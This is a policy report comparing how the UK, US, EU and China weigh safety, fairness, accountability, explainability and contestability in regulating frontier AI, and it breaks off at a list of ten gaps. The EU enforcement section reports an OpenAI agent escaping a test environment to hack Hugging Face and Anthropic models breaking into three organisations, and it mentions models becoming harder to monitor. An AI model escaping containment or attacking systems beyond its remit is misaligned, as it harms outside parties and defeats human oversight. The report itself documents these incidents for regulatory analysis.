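# How the UK, the US, the EU and China Rank Safety, Fairness, Accountability, Explainability and Contestability in Governing Frontier AI

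## The five values and what it means for a government to rank them

Most governments that make rules for artificial intelligence (AI) start from a short list of values. The United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and China all say they want AI that is safe, fair, explainable and accountable. The UK adds a fifth value, contestability, meaning that people can challenge a system's decisions about them. But the four governments give these words different meanings and different legal force, and when two values conflict, they do not all prioritize the same one.

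The list is also older than the systems that now worry governments most, which go by the name of frontier AI.

### Frontier AI, training compute and open weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whose abilities and risks nobody fully knows when developers train them. The idea entered diplomacy through *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. In it, 28 countries and the EU described models that match or exceed the best of the day, and acknowledged that people do not fully understand what these models can do, which makes it hard to predict. They were most worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. A model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now, so a law cannot simply list the models it covers, and lawmakers have looked for a numerical threshold instead.

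Lawmakers chose training compute as their measure, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Engineers estimate it by multiplying about six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the number of tokens (fragments of text in the training data). For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in its strictest class, so the presumption would apply to this one. Compute suits lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the finished model. It is a crude measure of danger, since better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

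An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. After release, the developer cannot recall the parameters or cut off a user who abuses the model.

### Where the list comes from

The common ancestor is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, the UK and the US among them, and the EU takes part in its work. Its ministers adopted five principles in May 2019:

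- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD revised its AI principles in 2023 and 2024, partly to cover generative AI. China is connected to them indirectly, as a member of the G20, whose leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD text in June 2019. The OECD counted eight non-members that had adhered to its principles by December 2023, and China was not one of them.

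The UK's 2023 White Paper reworked the OECD's list into five principles. Under them, AI should be safe, secure and robust, treat people fairly, and be as transparent and explainable as the setting requires. Organisations should also govern their systems so that someone is accountable for them, and people should be able to contest harmful outcomes and seek redress. The White Paper dropped inclusive growth and gave contestability more prominence. In the OECD text, contestability is one line inside the transparency principle, under which people harmed by a system should get enough information to challenge its output. That information is worth less than a hearing, because nobody has to listen to the challenge. The UK version covers contesting the decision itself, but the government left all five principles out of statute and created no new route to redress.

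### What each value covers

**Safety** means preventing serious harm from an AI system, whether caused by accident, misuse or loss of control. Loss of control means that a system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. If a developer finds before release that its model will guide a novice through breaking into a hospital's network, blocking that ability or holding the model back is a safety measure. The OECD's 2024 revision of its AI Principles added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that threatens undue harm.

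**Fairness** is the absence of unjustified discrimination or bias in what a system does to people, but people disagree about what counts as unjustified. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica and the company Northpointe disagreed about the fairness of software that helped American judges decide on bail and sentences. According to *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)* (Probasco and Curlee, 2023), some analysts thought the two sides disagreed less about the statistics than about the goal. One possible goal is for the software's predictions to be equally good across races, and another is for its errors to fall equally across races. No imperfect predictor can do both when the groups reoffend at different recorded rates.

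**Explainability** is the degree to which someone can get a true and useful account of why a system produced a given output. It differs from transparency, which is the disclosure of facts about a system such as its existence, data, tests and limits. A bank is transparent if it tells customers that it scores loan applications with AI and publishes its error rates, but a refused applicant has an explanation only after learning, for example, that two missed payments tipped the decision. A bank may be able to disclose those facts without being able to explain the decision, and frontier developers are often in the same position. The UK government acknowledged in the White Paper that people cannot always make sense of a system's logic, and said that in many settings this poses no substantial risk. It added that the right explanation depends on who asks: an engineer testing a self-driving car needs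 more than its passenger, and a regulator investigating a crash needs enough to assign responsibility.

**Accountability** means that an identified person or organisation must answer for what a system does, to a body able to impose consequences. If a hospital's AI triage system sends a seriously ill patient home, the hospital, the firm that sold the system and the developer of the underlying model can each blame the others. Accountability exists only if the law settles which of them answers, and to whom. The White Paper uses a weaker definition, under which organisations should take appropriate measures so that their systems work properly, which is closer to diligence than to answering for a failure.

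**Contestability** is the ability of an affected person to challenge an AI-based decision and have it reviewed or put right. The UK government described it in a press release, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, as "clear routes to dispute harmful outcomes". A job applicant rejected by screening software has contestability if she can get a recruiter to reread her application and reverse the result. Accountability alone would not give her this, because a regulator could fine the employer heavily and she might still not get an interview.

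### When the values pull against each other

The OECD's ministers called their principles complementary and asked readers to consider them as a whole. That is a reasonable way to draft principles, but it provides no rule for when upholding one value means compromising another.

The clearest conflict is between openness about a model and safety. An outside auditor who wants to know whether a model's safeguards work needs to see how the filters operate, which prompts got past them in testing and how the developer patched the gaps. The same information would help an attacker. Releasing the weights makes the conflict worse, because researchers can then examine the model without the developer's permission, but criminals can also train it to stop refusing requests. A government that requires full publication ranks transparency above safety, while one that confines the details to a state laboratory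 ranks safety higher and leaves the public to trust the laboratory.

Explanations raise a similar difficulty. Probasco and Curlee, who compared guidance from the US and four allies, warned that one country may expect an explanation to include data that another wants left out for security or privacy reasons. Fairness can also conflict with privacy, because a lender must record or infer its applicants' race to check its refusals for racial bias. Caution can cause harm too, and regulators told the UK government that an assessment of AI's risks should count the harm from *not* using it, for instance in medicine.

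### Four ways to read a ranking

Governments rarely announce that they put one value above another. An observer has to infer it, and there are four places to look.

The easiest way to estimate how a government ranks the values is to measure how much of its laws, strategies and guidance concerns each one. Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, did this for 11 rulebooks and found that over 30 percent of China's requirements served fairness, a larger share than in any other jurisdiction they covered. These shares are an imperfect guide to a government's priorities because they give a minor paperwork duty the same weight as a ban.

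A stricter test is whether a value has legal force, meaning that someone who ignores it breaks the law. An OECD recommendation fails this test because it is only a political commitment. The legal duty may also come from a statute that has nothing to do with AI. The White Paper's fairness principle binds no company, but the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination in Britain whether a manager or a program makes the decision.

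A government's spending and staffing can also show how it ranks the values. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023 to test frontier models. Safety ranks high if we judge by where the government put its engineers. But AISI is not a regulator, and funding it does not oblige developers to do anything.

Penalties (fines, bans, product withdrawals and court orders) come last. A duty that nobody has enforced may still change behaviour, but a company will reasonably take it less seriously.

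These measures can produce different results for the same country because different people control them and work at different speeds. A minister can publish a strategy within months. A legislature may need years to turn it into legal duties, and a regulator then needs a case, evidence and a decision that survives appeal. Because frontier AI is so young, texts and budgets will therefore come before penalties even where a government is sincere.

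Spending and fines are also uneven evidence of how a government ranks the values. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, so a government that cares about safety has to spend. Contestability costs the state little if banks and employers must do the reviewing, so a small budget for it doesn't show that the government ranks it low. A rejected applicant can complain and start a fairness case, while a near miss inside a laboratory has no victim and perhaps no witness outside the company. A count of fines will therefore tend to overstate the priority given to fairness and understate the priority given to safety. Few fines may also mean that companies comply.

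Some of the four measures are more reliable than others. Statements commit a government to the least, so where a statement and a statute disagree, the statute is better evidence of what the government will insist on. Frontier safety is an exception. Much of the law there is too new to have a track record, so spending may be the best evidence available.

### From a joint declaration to a public split

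The UK, the US, the EU and China all signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The declaration lists transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability and safety among the issues that need attention and calls all of them critically important, but it does not list contestability. Most of the text deals with frontier safety, and it allows signatories' policies to differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, together with ten companies, backed a statement on testing models, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The group included the US and the UK but not China.

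The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, had even fewer government signatories. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Washington think tank CSIS counted 11, most of them Western, compared with 29 at Bletchley. Some AI companies made commitments on frontier safety.

The four governments split publicly in Paris on 11 February 2025. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus to investment and adoption. The closing statement, as quoted by DW (2025), called for AI that was "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that backed it, including China. The EU also signed, but the US and the UK refused.

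Their reasons had little in common. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions of national security. According to a note at the head of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the text covered only civil uses, as had those of the earlier summits, so that limit alone cannot explain the refusal. Washington reportedly disliked the stress on multilateral action and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, and Vice President JD Vance used his visit to warn against "excessive regulation". Days later the UK replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute.

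Signing also revealed little about priorities. CSIS noted that when President Macron described a European model for AI, he spoke of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, but did not mention fundamental rights and safety, on which the EU had built its AI Act.

The India summit of February 2026 produced the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text on access, skills and growth that names none of the five values, and voluntary company pledges to publish data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The US, the UK, the EU and China are all on the list of endorsers (AI Impact Summit, 2026), which had grown to 91 countries and organisations by 24 February (IANS, 2026, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*).

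Safety became a central concern again in the autumn. On 9 November 2026 President Macron convened governments and companies for a remote meeting, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham took part for the UK and offered AISI's expertise, as Libnanews reported in *International security of the AI* (2026). Seven companies joined, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They are to put non-sensitive test results in a public directory, which is one practical response to the problem that information useful to auditors is also useful to attackers. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

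On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He added that the two countries would go on competing.

Each of the four has its own instruments and lead bodies at home:

| Jurisdiction | Main instruments | Lead body |
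|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Five principles of the 2023 White Paper; existing law, including the Equality Act 2010 and data protection law | Existing regulators, each in its own field; AISI for testing |
| United States | Presidential executive orders; state laws | No single regulator; Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for testing |
| European Union | AI Act; General Data Protection Regulation | European Commission, through its AI Office |
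| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services; other rules on algorithms and online content | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) |

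## The European Union: binding rules that join product safety to fundamental rights

The European Union wrote its values into law in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages up to 2028. It binds companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and organisations that use AI professionally in the EU.

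The case for the Act starts from the weakness of principles that no statute enforces. On this view, the value of a right depends largely on the duties it places on others. If a screening program marks down a job applicant because of her surname, she will seldom find out, and if she does, the company holds all the records she needs to prove it. Urging the company to be fair changes little, but a law can make the developer examine its training data before the sale, keep records and show them to an inspector. This gives the work to the party able to do it and protects even applicants who never suspect anything.

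The case for the Act also rests on the single market. Without a common law, a developer selling across the EU might have to satisfy up to 27 national AI laws. The Act largely stops member states from adding their own requirements on the matters it covers. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, made this argument when enforcement began in August 2026, describing in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* a framework that "gives innovators legal certainty while protecting the public interest". The size of the single market also gives the EU leverage over foreign developers. Most frontier companies are American or Chinese, and they could give up selling in one mid-sized country much more easily than in the whole EU.

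### Product safety and the Charter

EU law on lifts, toys and medical devices works in steps. The legislature sets essential requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies write the technical detail. A manufacturer that follows the published standards can presume that its product meets the law. Before selling the product, it must document this in a conformity assessment, which an independent certifier has to carry out for some products. National authorities check products on the market and can order dangerous ones withdrawn. The AI Act applies the same steps to high-risk AI, which gives the EU a company to hold responsible, evidence from before the sale and a way to withdraw the product.

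The Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, widens the idea of harm beyond the injuries that older product law mostly addressed. It protects privacy, equality, dignity and access to a court, which is why the Act covers a credit-scoring program that could never physically hurt anyone. The Charter also underlies the Act's outright bans and the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which certain users of high-risk systems must complete before using them. The Commission published a draft template for that assessment in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

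Product safety and fundamental rights do not fit together easily. Engineers can test a lift cable until it fails and then set a safe load, but they cannot set a similar limit for discrimination while people still disagree about how to measure it. Product law leaves much of the detail to technical committees, which have no special authority to settle that disagreement. It also mostly imposes duties on companies and gives individuals few claims of their own. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is an exception, but people harmed by an AI system will usually have to rely on other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. Many providers of high-risk systems may also assess their own conformity without an outside certifier. Amnesty International has criticised the Act on human rights grounds, arguing among other things that it fails to protect migrants and refugees equally.

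### The risk tiers

The Act grades AI systems by the harm their use could cause and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The dates below are those in force since July 2026, as set out in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

| Category | Examples | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work and in schools; untargeted scraping of facial images | Outright ban | 2 February 2025 |
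| Prohibited practices added in 2026 | AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Outright ban | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk, sensitive uses | Recruitment, credit scoring, policing, migration, justice | Risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated products | AI in medical devices, toys and lifts | The same | 2 August 2028 |
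| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure and labelling | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | None | – |
| General-purpose models | Models behind chatbots and coding tools | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 2 August 2025 |

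A system's tier depends on its use. If a bank runs its credit scoring, customer chatbot and spam filter on the same model, the credit scoring is high-risk, while the bank only has to disclose that the chatbot is a machine and has no duties for the spam filter. Tiers based on use worked badly for general-purpose models, because a developer cannot know what its customers will do with such a model. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

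The maximum fines also indicate an order of priority. A company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the duties on high-risk systems or general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 percent. On paper, the EU therefore treats social scoring, a prohibited practice, as a more serious offence than neglecting the safety of a frontier model.

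### The frontier regime, step by step

The basic duties in Article 53 require every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, tell the companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. These are mostly transparency duties, and none requires the provider to explain individual outputs.

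The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider must notify the Commission. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model lacks the dangerous capabilities. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or reach. This partly makes up for the fact that compute is a crude measure.

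Article 55 adds the safety duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties apply even if the developer releases the model's weights. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), some open-source models are exempt from part of the paperwork, but those with systemic risk are not.

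Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts filled in the detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A signatory to that chapter writes a framework for managing severe risks, including the levels of risk it will accept. For each model, it identifies risks, tests for them, compares the results with those levels and adds safeguards where necessary, so much depends on limits the developer sets for itself. It sends the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market, then continues to monitor for incidents.

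Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reproduces the Commission's list of systemic risks: loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and threats to fundamental rights. The Code requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess the first four. Threats to fundamental rights come under a broader search for other risks, so these rights have a less prominent place in the frontier regime.

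Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Although the Code is voluntary, Meta is still bound by the duties and has to prove its compliance some other way.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

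For the first year, the Commission could not punish a provider that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to 3 percent of that, or €600 million. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

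The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, usually begins by asking the provider for information. Under Article 91 it can require documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance, and it can seek a fine for false or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, it can test the model itself under Article 92.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests, on safety, covered how providers secure their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them and how the companies monitor use after release. The other, on copyright, went to providers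 that had not published adequate summaries of their training content. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about twenty the copyright questions, according to *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. Mondaq gives more than 30 for the copyright set alone, which is probably the total for both. Chinese companies were among the recipients.

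The AI Office's first hard case involved two incidents. In July, an OpenAI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own) escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies briefed the Commission before they went public. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that they also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November it had asked both companies for more information. Uuk, citing the news site Rapporteur, writes that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and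 what the companies have changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue this exempts the laboratories' tests. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The lawyers have a point about the wording, but their reading would leave a strange gap, since Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion whether or not OpenAI had released the models responsible. The exemption would presumably be harder to invoke for a model already on sale. Neither side has had to defend its reading in court, and the reach of the Commission's powers will remain uncertain until it tries to penalise a company over a test.

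Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has also tried persuasion. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, she backed AI companies' calls to "pace the frontier" and promised to invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support them. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) observed that the steps she announced against AI-enabled hacking amounted to partnerships and a meeting. As far as public reports show, that meeting had not taken place by early December.

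EU leaders held their first strategic discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, with Arthur Mensch of Mistral and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and spent much of it on how to finance European models. António Costa, the president of the European Council, called clear oversight a condition of public trust, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026), and the leaders will return to the subject on 5 February 2027. In a video message on 3 December, mainly about the use of AI in industry, von der Leyen repeated that people must stay in control of the technology, caleaeuropeana.ro's *Von der Leyen* reported.

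### The Digital Omnibus: repair or retreat

The high-risk duties for sensitive uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), entered into force and moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The delay's effects will last beyond those dates. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its developer later significantly changes its design. Systems for public authorities are treated more strictly. A company that starts selling a recruitment program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without having to meet the high-risk rules, and would have a reason not to redesign it.

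Supporters can reasonably call this a repair. The legislators explained in the recitals that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. A developer without standards has to guess what counts as an adequate check for bias, and it needs an authority to tell it whether it guessed right. The Omnibus left the core duties unchanged and added the two bans on sexual imagery, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

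Critics see a retreat under economic pressure. According to a summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, The New York Times drew on more than 20 interviews to report in September that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that a law once hailed as a blueprint had become a cautionary tale. Both accounts can be true, since late standards give a government that is having second thoughts a respectable reason to wait. The fixed dates are evidence of repair, because legislators who wanted to shelve the duties quietly could have tied them to the publication of the standards, with no deadline. A second postponement in 2027 would make that explanation much harder to believe.

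The start dates for the frontier duties did not change. In December 2026, developers of frontier models must already assess whether people could lose control of their models, but the Act does not yet require developers of recruitment software to check their training data for bias. The high-risk chapter contains most of the Act's rules on fairness and much of what would make a decision explainable. Other EU law still protects job applicants from discrimination and protects their personal data, but the AI Act adds little to that protection for now. In practice, the EU has put frontier safety ahead of fairness and explainability, although the Act gives all three equal legal force and its heaviest fines enforce rules that protect rights.

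This order may reflect practical convenience more than the EU's priorities. The frontier rules concern perhaps a dozen companies and one supervisor, and the Code of Practice could stand in for the missing standards. The high-risk rules cover a very large number of employers, banks and public bodies, and need working authorities in 27 countries. Most of the bans, which also protect rights, came into force first, in February 2025, and needed far less technical preparation.

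### Cost, standards and staff

The most common objection is cost. Documentation and testing cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, and the US government opposes international regulation, arguing that it holds back innovation. Virkkunen replies that sensible rules build the trust that innovation depends on. The Act also places most AI in the minimal-risk tier and sets lower maximum fines for small companies.

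There is little evidence yet for either side, because the most expensive duties have not begun. Von der Leyen said in Dublin that 37 percent of EU businesses and 66 percent of Finnish businesses used AI in 2025, The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Finnish companies are subject to the same Act as the rest, so something else must explain most of that gap. But these figures cover only the use of AI, and developers could still find the Act a serious burden.

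The criticism that the standards are slow is harder to answer, because the legislators have conceded it. The fixed dates put pressure on the standards bodies, but if the standards are late again, companies will face binding duties without the detail they need to meet them. The Code of Practice suggests that experts can write usable guidance faster, but it covered a much narrower subject and did not have to define fair treatment in recruitment, policing and credit.

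The EU also has few enforcement staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its powers began, and the New York Times put the office's AI safety unit at about 40 in September. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The Commission can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford and a channel for whistleblowers. A small team may be enough if it concentrates on a few companies. About ten are on the safety list, so 36 people would allow three or four for each. Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI told Soares that regulators should focus on the few providers with the most capable models.

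Even so, three or four officials cannot repeat a frontier developer's tests, so they must rely heavily on what the company tells them. The Future Society and two other organisations warned EU leaders in a November open letter, which Uuk summarised, that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, and urged the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Lack of money is not the obvious obstacle, since the EU is mobilising around €30 billion for large AI computing centres.

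## The United Kingdom: existing regulators and a state testing institute

British governments have tried to avoid the trouble the EU had fitting general-purpose models into a law it had already drafted. They prefer to learn more before deciding whether to legislate.

The argument for relying on existing regulators is that officials who have supervised banks or hospitals for decades know how people in those fields come to harm, and most of their rules already cover decisions made with AI. If they all work from the same principles, they can decide what a good explanation requires for a mortgage and for a brain scan, whereas a single AI statute would have to define a good explanation for both. They can also revise their guidance in months, while Parliament may need years to amend an Act.

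Frontier models do not belong to any one sector, so the UK added a public institute with the skills to test them. Its scientists assess what the models can do and tell ministers, and Parliament can then legislate against the dangers they have measured. Foreign developers may also be more willing to show an unreleased model to scientists who can help them improve it than to an inspector with the power to fine them.

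### Five principles, no statute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published the White Paper in March 2023. It argued that rigid legal duties could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new developments, so it gave the five principles to regulators as guidance. Ministers expected to add a statutory duty later, once regulators had tried the principles and Parliament had time. No government has introduced that duty, which would only have required regulators to have regard to the principles and would not have bound companies directly.

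In February 2024 ministers asked the main regulators to explain how they were applying the principles. In their replies, the regulators mostly matched each principle to rules they already enforced. This was easiest for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), because data protection law already requires organisations to use personal data fairly, tell people about it and be able to show that they comply. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to try to secure good outcomes for retail customers, and on a regime that makes named senior managers answerable for parts of the business. Customers who are treated badly by a lender's model can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, so finance already has a working procedure for applying the contestability principle. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online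 Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including content that users made with AI.

The ICO can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, and Ofcom up to 10 percent.

In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged the sector-by-sector approach to be right in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. Doubts since then have been about its coverage and staffing. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Regulators told a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that they needed more money and closer cooperation, and that new statutory powers alone would not be enough. Their evidence suggests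 that the existing regulators cannot do all that the White Paper asked of them, and that an AI Act without funding would not help much.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a frontier AI taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It took the name AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit that November. It is a research organisation within a government department, and in 2025 it said it had more than 100 technical staff, some recruited from the leading AI companies. The Associated Press, in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, reported that AISI's American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI.

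The institute gets access to models by agreement, and developers may refuse. A developer may let the institute's staff test a model before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off to see what the underlying model can do. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 MPs found the institute had been unable to test some models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley, and that they asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused.

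AISI publishes some of its results and gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. One of its most widely quoted measurements is the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete on its own, judged by the time a skilled person would need. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* gives an early AISI estimate that this length was doubling every eight months. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that by May 2026 AISI's figure was five months, and that the newest models were improving faster still (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Tasks become about 2.8 times as long in a year if their length doubles every eight months, and about 5.3 times as long if it doubles every five.

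The institute changed its name in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that "security" better described its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also gave it a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. He insisted that the institute's work would not change, but said that it would not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. The lasting effect of the announcement was to confirm that fairness was the responsibility of other bodies. AISI has continued to study whether people could lose control of AI, as well as deliberate misuse.

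### Strong powers over uses, none over frontier models

The UK therefore has two systems with very different powers. Suppose a lender builds its credit scoring on a frontier model. If the scoring turns down women more often than men without good reason, the applicants can rely on the Equality Act and may also have rights under the UK's rules on automated decisions. Regulators can also investigate the lender. But if the same model can guide a novice through an attack on a power station, no British regulator has a power designed to make the developer submit the model for testing or delay its release.

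The UK's ranking depends on which of the tests of priority set out earlier is used. Fairness, explanation and redress rank higher by legal force, because at least some of the duties are binding and carry penalties. Frontier safety ranks higher by new spending. In 2024 the government offered regulators £10 million to improve their AI skills, a tenth of what the taskforce had started with. This comparison somewhat understates the regulators' resources, because their ordinary budgets also pay for work on AI, but it does show where ministers thought the state lacked knowledge.

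Ministers deny that they are trading one aim for another. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that people too often see a conflict between adopting AI and making it trustworthy (UK Parliament, 2026). Even so, ministers usually spoke of growth first. A minister replying to a debate on AI safety in December 2025 began with economic renewal, AI growth zones and access to computing power (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

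### The human rights committee

By the autumn of 2026, two parliamentary committees had decided that the arrangement needed a statute. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September after an inquiry of more than a year. It had received over 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. At one hearing, expert witnesses called the government's approach "deregulatory" and predicted that it would fail to protect people, Computer Weekly reported.

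The committee examined how AI affects the people it is used on. It heard of prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and cameras that scan faces in public without consent. It was most concerned about equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. People often do not know that a system has affected them, and when they do, they may find that no regulator covers the harm. The committee also objected that large developers can pass legal liability to the businesses that use their systems, since those businesses are often weaker and less able to find the fault.

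It asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Under this proposal, Parliament would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk, with strong sanctions. This risk-based structure is close to that of the EU's AI Act. The government's reply on 20 November stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

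### The business committee and its ten gaps

The second report came from MPs who were worried about what developers might build. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) how it began on 13 October by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished with AISI and government officials.

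Five weeks later, on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), numbered HC 689 and subtitled "AI safety and security". The MPs praised AISI's expertise but pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor any action when officials and a company disagree about a risk. They listed ten gaps:

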